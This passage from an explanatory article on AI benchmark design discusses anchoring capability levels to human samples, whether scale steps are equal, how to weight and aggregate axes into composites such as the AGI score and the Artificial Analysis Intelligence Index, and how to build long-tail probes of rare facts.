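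The human sample adds its own uncertainty. With 500 randomly chosen people, the percentile rank of a system near the median would have a margin of error of about 4 points, even if the system's score were known exactly. A sample of volunteers could introduce a larger error that recruiting more volunteers would not fix.

### A human standard without a human sample

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI systems with people, but use fixed pass marks to represent a "well-educated adult" instead of testing a sample of adults. For physics, chemistry and biology, the pass mark is a 5, the top grade, on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects. For common sense, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a test about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgements. For writing, it needs at least 4 out of 6 on essay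 questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.

These pass marks are easy to apply, and evaluators can use better tests as they appear. But they don't show how a system compares with well-educated adults as a group. The researchers note that a 5 on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at around the 80th percentile or higher, but that ranking includes only students who took the exam, most of whom had recently studied the subject. Many well-educated adults would probably fail a chemistry exam 20 years after their last lesson.

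The researchers acknowledge that full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree. Without a sample, nobody knows what share of graduates would meet it. Some tasks also leave room for judgement, and the researchers accept that graders could score them differently.

A pass mark also hides the difference between systems that pass, such as one that scores 86% on PIQA and one that scores 99%. This matters little if the purpose is to record whether a system has reached a milestone. But a designer who wants to claim that a system is better than most adults at a task needs to test adults on it.

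### Anchoring demand levels in the world population

Zhou and colleagues can interpret a demand level without a comparison group because their rubrics describe the tasks. On most of ADeLe's knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school, and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. However, the rubrics alone don't show whether level 4 of knowledge is as rare among people as level 4 of attention.

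*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to put all the axes on a common footing by linking each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would answer an item correctly, L is the item's level, and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, an item that 1% of people would answer correctly is at level 2, and one that 0.1% would answer correctly is at level 3. The original ADeLe scales used 10 as a rule of thumb for every axis.

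Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers therefore collected results from existing tests, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. For each item, they gave a model the question and answer, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate. They asked it to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

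They checked the method on samples whose overall success rates they already knew. They gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when using the subgroup's rate unchanged.

On TIMSS, the estimates were off by an average of 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so by that measure the language models' adjustments made the estimates worse. Estimating the world's success rate is harder still, because most of the world's people are unlike those who took the tests. The researchers found that errors grew with cultural distance, and warn that language models have Western biases.

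They then calculated a separate B for each axis from the estimated world success rates. The last column below shows what these values imply for an item two levels higher.

| Axis | Estimated B | How many times fewer people succeed two levels higher |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 290 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Almost no change |

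The exact values are unreliable. On the mind modelling and social cognition axis, items with higher demand levels appeared easier for people, probably because few items were at levels 3 and 4. But the other axes differ so much that it would be unwise to treat a level on one as equivalent to the same level on another.

### Anchoring demand levels in schoolchildren

In August 2026, a group of analysts plotted the ADeLe scores of 21 language models against the models' release dates. They also wanted a human comparison, but considered the extrapolation to the world's population too fragile to use. Instead, they directly used some of the underlying data, which consisted of 183 TIMSS questions for students aged 13 and 14 and the international success rate for each question.

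They had the success rate for each question but no individual answer sheets, so they constructed hypothetical students. They assumed that a good student, roughly at the top 20%, would correctly answer every question that at least 20% of real students got right and fail the rest. They calculated this student's ability levels in much the same way as a model's. They also constructed a median student.

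Real students are less consistent than the invented one, since a good student will sometimes miss an easy question and solve a hard one. Guessing probably makes the invented student too strong. If nobody understood a four-option question, about 25% of students would still get it right by chance, and the invented student would pass it. The comparison therefore shouldn't exaggerate how early the models caught up.

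The analysts combined the 18 scales into ten groups and had enough data to compare models with students on seven of them. The best models overtook the good student on all seven between mid-2023 and mid-2024. By 2024–2025, the best models had the knowledge that most graduate-level questions require.

On every group of scales, the best scores rose over time with no sign of a plateau. A straight line fitted the trend well except on attention. The line for volume is the easiest to interpret because, above the lowest levels, each level represents about ten times as much human working time, so a steady rise in level means exponential growth in the length of the tasks. Levels on the other scales don't correspond to a natural quantity like time, so a straight line doesn't show that ability grew by equal amounts each year.

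By the end of the period, at least one model had passed level 5 on every group of scales. For volume, level 5 means tasks that would take a competent person at least 16 hours. However, the battery contains no items rated above 5, so scores beyond that point come from extending a curve fitted to easier items. On the logistic curve described earlier, a model that gets 70% of level-5 items right would have an ability of 5.85 if the steepness is 1, and 6.69 if it is 0.5. The estimate of steepness depends on the items at level 5 and below and on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

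The estimates are therefore good evidence that most of the battery was too easy for the best models, but weak evidence of how far their abilities exceeded it. Writing level-6 rubrics and items would help measure that gap. The analysis also left out the Claude models, tool use, and anything that required images or sound. Adding models could raise the best score for each date but not lower it, so the frontier may have been higher than estimated.

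### Are the steps on a scale equal?

On an interval scale, a step of one unit always represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. If three people score 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test, the person with 6 is probably the best at mathematics. But it would be absurd to conclude that this person is 50% better than the one with 4, or that the difference in ability between these two is exactly twice the difference between the people with 3 and 4.

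The difficulty arises because the tester first infers a general tendency to answer such questions correctly, then infers mathematical ability from that tendency. Each step can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while keeping the order mostly intact.

More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. The logistic curve in Epoch's index treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A straight line would make the first gain more than three times as large as the second. Lewis notes that when Epoch's researchers compared a logistic curve with a straight line cut off at the ends, the two fitted the scores almost equally well. The data therefore can't determine which gains are equal.

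Time horizons have a natural unit, but the size of a gain is also open to interpretation. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 on tasks that take them 719 minutes. In minutes, that gain was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight to get from one minute to 293. Both descriptions of the time horizons are correct. Lewis thinks the one in minutes is plainly wrong as a description of capability, and this seems right, but the measurements themselves don't show it.

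*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post that Lewis builds on, is more optimistic about metrics that directly estimate real-world quantities, such as time horizons or an agent's profits. A designer can use such units where an axis allows it. For example, a working-memory axis could report how many digits a system can hold. Going from 7 digits to 14 doubles that number, which may be what a user needs to know, even if it doesn't double the system's memory ability in any broader sense.

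Despite Lewis's argument, systems can mostly still be ranked within an axis. If one system clearly outscores another on the same items, it is probably better at what those items measure. But this inference can fail when the items mix different skills. The earlier post describes one model that solves about 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Another solves 60% of the easier problems and 5% of the hardest. Which one is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

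Claims about thresholds also remain valid, such as "it usually succeeds at level 4" or "it is above the human median". People can sometimes rank the gaps between models too. The difference between GPT-2 and a current model is surely larger than that between two consecutive versions, although nobody can say how many times larger.

Levels can't support claims that depend on equal steps. A rise from level 2 to level 3 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 3 to 4, so a straight line on a chart of levels doesn't show that progress is steady. Levels also can't show what fraction of the way to human ability a system has come. Percentile steps may also be unequal. If an ability follows a bell curve, which is itself an assumption, moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th takes about three times as large a gain as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

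Comparing levels on different axes is even riskier, because the levels may be spaced differently, but percentiles allow a more limited comparison. If the system outperforms 90% of a sample of people on knowledge and 30% of the same people on attention, it ranks higher among them on knowledge. A designer can report the demand level to describe what the system can do, and the percentile to show how unusual that is in a named human sample.

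## How should the axes be weighted, and should they be added up?

The AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 adds up ten axes, each weighted at 10%. A system that earns 70% of the marks for on-the-spot reasoning gains 7 points, and a system with full marks on every axis scores 100%, which the researchers define as AGI.

| Axis | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points added to GPT-5's lead |
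|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 4 |
| Mathematical ability | 40% | 100% | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% | 7 |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | 6 |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | 0 |
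| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** | **30** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026. The 57% is therefore the score of a 2025 system and doesn't show how close the models of late 2026 are to AGI.

### Equal weights are still a choice

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and describe this as one of many possible configurations. The effect of equal weighting depends on how the designer has divided up the abilities. If a designer splits one axis into two, the ability it measured counts twice as much relative to the others. The table shows how the totals change when the axes change but the marks stay the same.

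| Change to the axes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% |
| Drop memory storage and speed | 30% | 68% |
| Drop mathematics and reading and writing | 21% | 46% |
| Merge the three memory axes into one | 29% | 65% |
| Split mathematics into its five parts | 31% | 69% |

Other researchers could defend several of these changes. Burnell and colleagues, for example, have a single axis for long-term memory and leave speed out of their ten axes. Changing the list would move GPT-5 from "halfway to AGI" to two-thirds of the way.

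The same problem arises inside each axis, where the narrow abilities have unequal weights. Speech recognition is worth 4 points of the AGI score and planning is worth 1. If these abilities had equal weights within each axis, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 53%, mainly because its marks for hearing came mostly from speech recognition.

No choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead, however, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten axes. The claim that GPT-5 has 57% of the abilities of an AGI does depend heavily on the weights. If every axis could have any weight from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total would range from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%.

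### Arithmetic, geometric and generalised means

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean: add up the n axis scores and divide by n. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. Both belong to a family called generalised means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The axis scores are s₁ to s_n, and p determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

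The choice of mean can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three axes, and system B scores 70, 70 and 65. A has the higher arithmetic mean (70 against 68.3), but B has the higher geometric mean (68.3 against 62.4).

| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70.0 | 68.3 | A |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | 68.3 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 54.0 | 68.2 | B |
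| Lowest score | 30.0 | 65.0 | B |

The order changes at a p of about 0.76, so even a slight departure from the arithmetic mean is enough.

The same thing happens with real models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* lists scores on 17 benchmarks that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 vs. 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 vs. 42.3). The reversal is mostly due to ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would lead on both means.

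A geometric mean responds to ratios, so a rise from 10 to 20 on one axis has the same effect as a rise from 40 to 80. This makes sense only if zero means the system has none of the ability. Many scales, including Epoch's capability index, have an arbitrary zero, so their scores should not go into a geometric mean. An arithmetic mean doesn't need a true zero, but it assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on an axis, which is also doubtful.

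### The coherence-based measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which first appeared in October 2025, argues that strengths can hide severe weaknesses in the AGI score. It proposes calculating the generalised mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. On a chart of the mean against p, this average is the area under the curve, rescaled so that a perfect system gets 100%.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
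|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(The paper gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now report.)

GPT-5's result is so low mainly because of one axis, long-term memory storage, where it scores zero. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other nine scores are. To avoid this, the paper replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the substitute were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39%.

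The averaged measure is sensitive to the same detail. It gives about 23% for the axis scores that add up to 57%. If GPT-5 earned just 1% of the marks for memory storage, the result would rise to about 36%. If it earned 30%, the result would be about 54%, although the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%. The paper also simulates the rise to 30% and treats the large gain as a sign that fixing the worst weakness matters most.

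That may be true, but the jump from 23% to 36% is hard to defend. No test of memory can reliably distinguish a system with none of the ability from one with a hundredth of it, and a composite should not move by 13 points on a difference nobody can measure. A designer using this measure should set the substitute for zero at the smallest score the test can detect, and publish the results for a few other values.

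The paper also compares its results with scores on hard reasoning tests. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored about 18% in the Pro version and 10% at the High setting, which is closer to its coherence score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support for the coherence measure, because a score on a hard test depends on which puzzles its designers included, and an easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean just as well. The scores also differ widely for Gemini 3 Pro, which gets 67% on the coherence measure across the 17 benchmarks and 31% on ARC-AGI-2.

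### Should strengths offset weaknesses?

The main argument against adding up the scores is that abilities depend on one another. An assistant that reasons brilliantly but forgets everything overnight can't run a month-long project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system could have an AGI score of 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, and that this form of "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do.

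*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* adds that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, but this correlation doesn't show that a weakness in one ability cancels out a strength in another.

There are also good reasons to allow some offsetting. Many jobs need only a few of the abilities, and a translator can work well without a sense of rhythm. Systems can work around some weaknesses. For example, a model with no long-term storage can reread its notes, which is enough for many shorter tasks. Zhou and colleagues' predictions of success on test items suggest that strengths partly make up for weaknesses.

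So the choice of rule should depend on the claim the composite is meant to support. A claim that a system is generally intelligent, in the sense of having no serious gaps, requires a rule that gives low scores a large effect. An arithmetic mean is better for tracking a field's average level over time, because it changes smoothly and doesn't depend on how the designer treats zeros.

### Where can unequal weights come from?

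A designer who knows how people will use a system can base the weights on that use. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scores models on six dimensions and provides seven sets of weights. The balanced set gives each dimension about 17%, while the set for medical triage gives 40% to the correctness of the answer and 30% to whether it survives small changes to the question. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks by considering which ones provide useful evidence about work in financial services. These weights are the easiest to justify, but they apply only to the intended use, and a suite that measures general ability has no single intended use.

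Expert judgement is more flexible, and it can draw on data about what people prefer. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) learned its weights from plans that people had preferred. It first set effectiveness at 70% of the weight and efficiency at 30% by judgement, so the data determined only how to divide each share.

Statistical methods, such as the one behind Epoch's index, derive weights from the scores themselves. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks instead of models, uses a method called CRITIC. CRITIC gives more weight to dimensions whose scores vary widely and correlate weakly with those of the other dimensions. Across 158 benchmarks, the weights for the three dimensions were nearly equal, at 33%, 36% and 32%.

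These methods are less arbitrary than expert judgement, but they measure how informative an axis is about the systems in the data, not how much it matters. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 were the only models in the data, CRITIC would give memory storage a weight of zero, because both models scored zero on it. Someone looking for gaps in general intelligence would want to give it a high weight for the same reason.

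### The weights of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a widely cited composite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has four categories at 25% each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights of the nine tests:

| Category | Tests and their weights in the whole index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
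| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard problems) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The category weights were also equal in January 2026. In June, the firm raised the agents category to 34% and cut the general category to 18% to emphasise agentic tasks, and in October it returned to four equal weights. The firm evidently treats the weights as a judgement it can revise.

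The four categories have equal weights, but the abilities they test overlap. Terminal-Bench, in the coding category, and Terminal-Bench-Science, in the science category, both require a model to use a computer's command line. Together they make up 25% of the index, so command-line skill could count as much as a whole category. Individual questions also differ greatly in weight. CritPt's 40 physics problems make up 10% of the index and AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions make up 15%, so one CritPt problem counts about 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question.

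*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) shows the four category scores next to the total. In early November, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. A company looking for a model to handle office documents would learn more from the knowledge work score than from the total.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, shows that different weights can reverse the order of two close competitors. The index counts accuracy on the test at 10% and the avoidance of hallucination at 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. With the index's weights,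 Gemini would get 6.0 points from this test and Claude 6.4. AA-Omniscience's own score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, put Gemini ahead by 13 to 10 on the same answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory. It is designed to keep the same scale over time, so that users can compare models released years apart. An Intelligence Index score is easier to break down, because anyone can see how many points each test contributes.

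### Stated weight and real influence

An axis affects a ranking only if systems score differently on it. Suppose three models score 80, 60 and 40 in mathematics and 50, 52 and 54 in social understanding. If each axis has a weight of 50%, their composite scores are 65, 56 and 47. Despite the equal weights, the composite ranks the models in the same order as mathematics and the reverse order of social understanding.

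If w is an axis's stated weight, s its scores and C the composite scores, the axis's share of the variation in the composite is:

share = w × Cov(s, C) / Var(C)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the axis and the composite rise and fall together, and Var is the composite's variance. The shares always add up to 1. In this example, they are 1.11 for mathematics and −0.11 for social understanding.

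The AGI scores show the same effect. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed together make up 30% of the stated weight, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored the same on all three, so these axes added nothing to GPT-5's 30-point lead. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing also make up 30% of the weight, and they account for 19 points of the lead.

A test's influence also depends on how the designer converts its scores to a common scale. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts to a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The test has a stated weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points on the 100-point index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points, even though the stated weight would still be 15%.

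Designers can weight tests to correct for unequal spread in their scores. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models can improve AI agents, combines five tests and uses two reference systems, one weak and one stronger, to set the weights. Each test's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the two systems' scores on it. If the gap were 5 points on one test and 20 on another, the first would get four times the weight, and closing either gap would add the same amount to the composite score. The actual weights range from 7% to 29% and are fixed for every model, so adding a model doesn't change the others' scores.

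A small gap may be mostly noise. If the reference systems differ by 2 points on a test with a margin of error of 3 points, a large weight magnifies the error. Designers should make this correction only on axes where the gap is clearly larger than the margin of error.

Correlated axes can count the same strength twice. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* found a correlation of 0.93 between the correctness of a model's answers and their consistency over repeated attempts. For users who care most about accuracy, it weights correctness at 50% and consistency at only 10%, since near-equal weights would largely repeat one signal. The number of measures in a group also affects its weight. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests tool use on long financial tasks, takes an unweighted mean of nine measures. A language model judges six of them, so that group has 67% of the weight.

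### Checking whether the weights matter

Statisticians who build composite indicators, such as rankings of countries or universities, commonly run a sensitivity analysis. They recalculate the composite under other reasonable weights and rules and report what changes.

FinTrace did this for 13 models. It left out one measure at a time, rebalanced the groups, and replaced the mean with the median. The ranking stayed almost the same. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was at least 0.974. With 13 models and no ties, 0.974 means only one of the 78 pairs changed order. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, the ranking of 14 models changed somewhat more. The correlation between the rankings under learned and equal weights was 0.93 in one condition and 0.89 in the other, with the changes mostly among the mid-ranked models.

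These results are reassuring about the overall order, but they don't show that weights are unimportant. When one model is better than another at almost everything, almost any weights will rank it higher, and most pairs in a typical ranking are like this. The correlation between two rankings can be high even when the two leading models swap places, and they may be the only pair a buyer cares about.

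Changing the weights can also alter the main conclusion while barely affecting the ranking. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 language models on how well they imitate people answering surveys. Equal weights produced almost the same order of models as the default weights, with a correlation of 0.99. But the weights did affect whether the best model beat a conventional statistical method. The two were level with the default weights, but the language model was clearly ahead with weights that emphasised differences between demographic groups and how one answer explains another. A sensitivity analysis should therefore check every conclusion that the composite will support, including comparisons with people or with a pass mark.

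### Letting the axes vote

Instead of adding scores, a designer can rank the systems on each axis and combine the rankings with a voting rule, as if each axis were a voter. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the average score with voting rules on benchmarks with many tasks. Voting rules use only the order of the systems on each axis, so the points on an axis don't have to be equal in size.

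Voting has its own problems, such as failing to produce a winner. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, using measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Counting each measure as one vote, every model lost to another by two votes to one, so there was no winner. A search found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

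Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles, but then adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude. Claude dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, so GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude overall.

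Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule for three or more options can always avoid such problems while meeting a few other basic conditions. One condition is that the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. Real benchmarks don't produce every combination, so Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in which majority voting avoids these problems. In one pattern, the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the models on either side lower the further they are from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested, or about 41%.

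Gordienko and colleagues report that Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem in 2024 to describe a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks in a benchmark rank the models identically, adding a new model can't change the order of the others, but the extra tasks add no information. The more the tasks' rankings differ, the more information they add and the more easily the combined ranking changes. This is awkward for a multi-axis suite, because its designer chooses axes for their differences. The trade-off is probably milder between abilities such as reasoning and knowledge than between accuracy and speed, since scores for different abilities tend to rise together.

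A mean of fixed scores avoids the problem with newcomers. If GPT-5 has 57%, testing another model can't change that. The problem returns if the designer scores models on each axis by their position among those tested, or rescales the axis so that the best current model gets 100%.

### Publishing only a profile, or setting a minimum

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile as well as the AGI score, because the total could mislead. A designer could go further and publish only the profile, which avoids claiming that one point of memory is worth one point of mathematics. But readers who need a ranking will probably average the axes themselves, weighting them equally without thinking about it. It seems better to publish a composite score with the rule for computing it, and to let users change the weights, as *Plausible but Not Valid* does with a settings file.

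A suite can also require a minimum score on every axis, as Burnell and colleagues do when they look for systems above the human median on all ten. This suits claims about generality because a high score on one axis can't make up for a low score on another, but it is sensitive to measurement error. If a system is good enough on every axis but each of the ten tests has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, the system will fail at least one test about 65% of the time. A designer can reduce this risk by failing a system only when its score is below the minimum by more than the margin of error.

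A suite can also combine minimums with an average. AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, gives a model partial credit for the objectives it completes in an office task, but no credit if it breaks a rule it was supposed to follow. A suite could similarly set a minimum score for each axis, publish the composite only for systems that meet every minimum, and name the failed axes for the rest.

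### Should a long-tail probe count towards the composite?

A long-tail probe should usually stay outside the composite score. Suppose a designer gives nine axes and one probe equal weights, and the probe covers a situation that comes up once in 1,000 uses. The probe's 10% weight is 100 times its share of real use. If the designer weights it by frequency instead, a system that fails every item in the probe loses only 0.1 points out of 100. A probe also usually draws on abilities that the axes already measure, so including it may count them twice.

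A serious fault can have little effect on the total score even when its axis has a fairly large weight. The Intelligence Index gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination, so cutting Gemini 3 Pro Preview's hallucination rate from 88% to zero would have raised its score by only 4.4 points. Anyone who relies on a model for facts would consider that a much bigger improvement than 4.4 points suggests.

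Including a probe makes more sense when the composite estimates expected harm in one particular application and the harm from each kind of failure is known. If a rare case comes up once in 1,000 uses and failing it does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, it should get about a third of the total weight. The designer of a suite for general ability has no such harm figures, so they should report the probe's failure rate beside the composite, with its own margin of error.

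## What is a long-tail probe, and how is one built?

In any large collection of text, a few words are extremely common and most are rare. A graph of the word counts, ordered from most to least common, drops steeply and then flattens into a long tail. In the simplest version of this pattern, known as Zipf's law, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the top 100 would make up about 43% of the text, and the rarest 90,000 would together make up about 19%, even though each of them hardly ever appears.

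A long-tail probe takes its items from the tail on purpose. Researchers disagree about where the tail begins and even about what has to be rare. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition in the work they surveyed. They count little-known people and places, specialist knowledge, languages with little written text, poorly documented history, and events too recent for a model's training data. Other researchers use the term for unusual tasks or for occasional mistakes. It helps to separate three kinds of probe:

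| Kind of probe | What is rare | Example item | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | The information needed | Where was this little-known cartoonist born? | The system never learned the fact or can't retrieve it |
| Unfamiliar tasks | The kind of problem | What is the best move in a game that developers probably didn't train for? | A skill doesn't carry over to new problems |
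| Rare failures | The system's mistakes | An easy sum, asked many times | The system is unreliable at something it can do |

A system may do well on one kind and badly on another. Access to a search engine would help with the cartoonist, for example, but wouldn't stop occasional slips in arithmetic.

### Rarity and difficulty

If a probe mixes up rarity and difficulty, its results can't show which of them caused a failure. The name of a small village's only pub is a rare fact but an easy one for anyone who has been there, while the proof of a difficult theorem may be in hundreds of textbooks.

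Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, its designers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. They therefore kept questions because models failed them, whatever the reason, though people often treat the exam as a test of the outer edge of knowledge. Many of the surviving questions are obscure, such as one about the tendons supported by a particular bone in a hummingbird, and *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) classifies "knowledge obscurity" as the source of the exam's difficulty.

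This kind of selection biases the scores. Suppose a model has no chance on 500 candidate questions and a 50% chance on another 500, so its expected score is 25%. The designer asks each question once and keeps the 750 or so that the model gets wrong. On the finished test, the model will get about half of the 250 remaining easier questions right, for a score of about 17%. Its score falls because the designer has removed the questions on which it was lucky. An equally able model that wasn't used for filtering would probably score higher, because the filter would remove fewer of its lucky answers.

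When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. Some of that rise would have happened without any progress, because the filter had removed the older models' lucky answers but not the newer model's, but this could hardly explain most of it. AI Stats' *humanitys last exam*, a table of reported results, lists 64.5% for the leading Claude models of June 2026. Those models used tools, which can make obscure facts much easier to find, so that figure isn't directly comparable with scores from models without tools. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

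A question can also be difficult without requiring rare knowledge. In one of Patel and colleagues' items, a historian presents a letter dated 4 October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. Many people know roughly what a ZIP code is, and anyone can look up the date, but it is hard to notice the problem instead of answering the question as asked.

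A designer who wants to measure the effect of rarity should choose items by a criterion that doesn't depend on the tested systems' answers, such as how often a fact appears in a database. If the designer must do some filtering by difficulty, the ranking should exclude the models used as filters.

### Finding rare facts

The most direct way to measure rarity is to count how often something appears in a model's training data. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) could do this in *LongTail-Swap* because they studied small models trained on two public text collections, one of 10 million words and the other of 100 million. They sorted the nouns and verbs into bins by how often they appeared: once, two or three times, four to seven times, and so on up to 512 times or more. They left out rare words with much more common forms, since "cat" is not really new to a model that has often seen "cats".

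The large language model Llama 3.1 405B then wrote a sentence for each word. The researchers paired sentences whose words came from the same bin and swapped the words. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" became "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence than to the incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%. The two words are about equally common and each appears in one correct and one incorrect sentence, so a model can't succeed just by favoring the more common word.

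Some words appear so rarely that the training text may not show what they mean. To check this, the researchers took a sentence from the training data, replaced the rare word with an invented one, "blick", and asked the large model which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They dropped the pair if the model chose wrongly. This makes the test fair, but it also removes the rare words that are hardest to learn, so the results probably understate how much trouble the models have with rare words in general.

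Two other tasks tested grammar. One swapped forms of the same word, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night", and the other tested agreement, as in "The strategists analyzes". The table shows how many percentage points average accuracy fell from the most common bin to the rarest.

| Task | Models trained on 10 million words | Models trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
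| Word form | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| All three | 20.8 | 16.3 |

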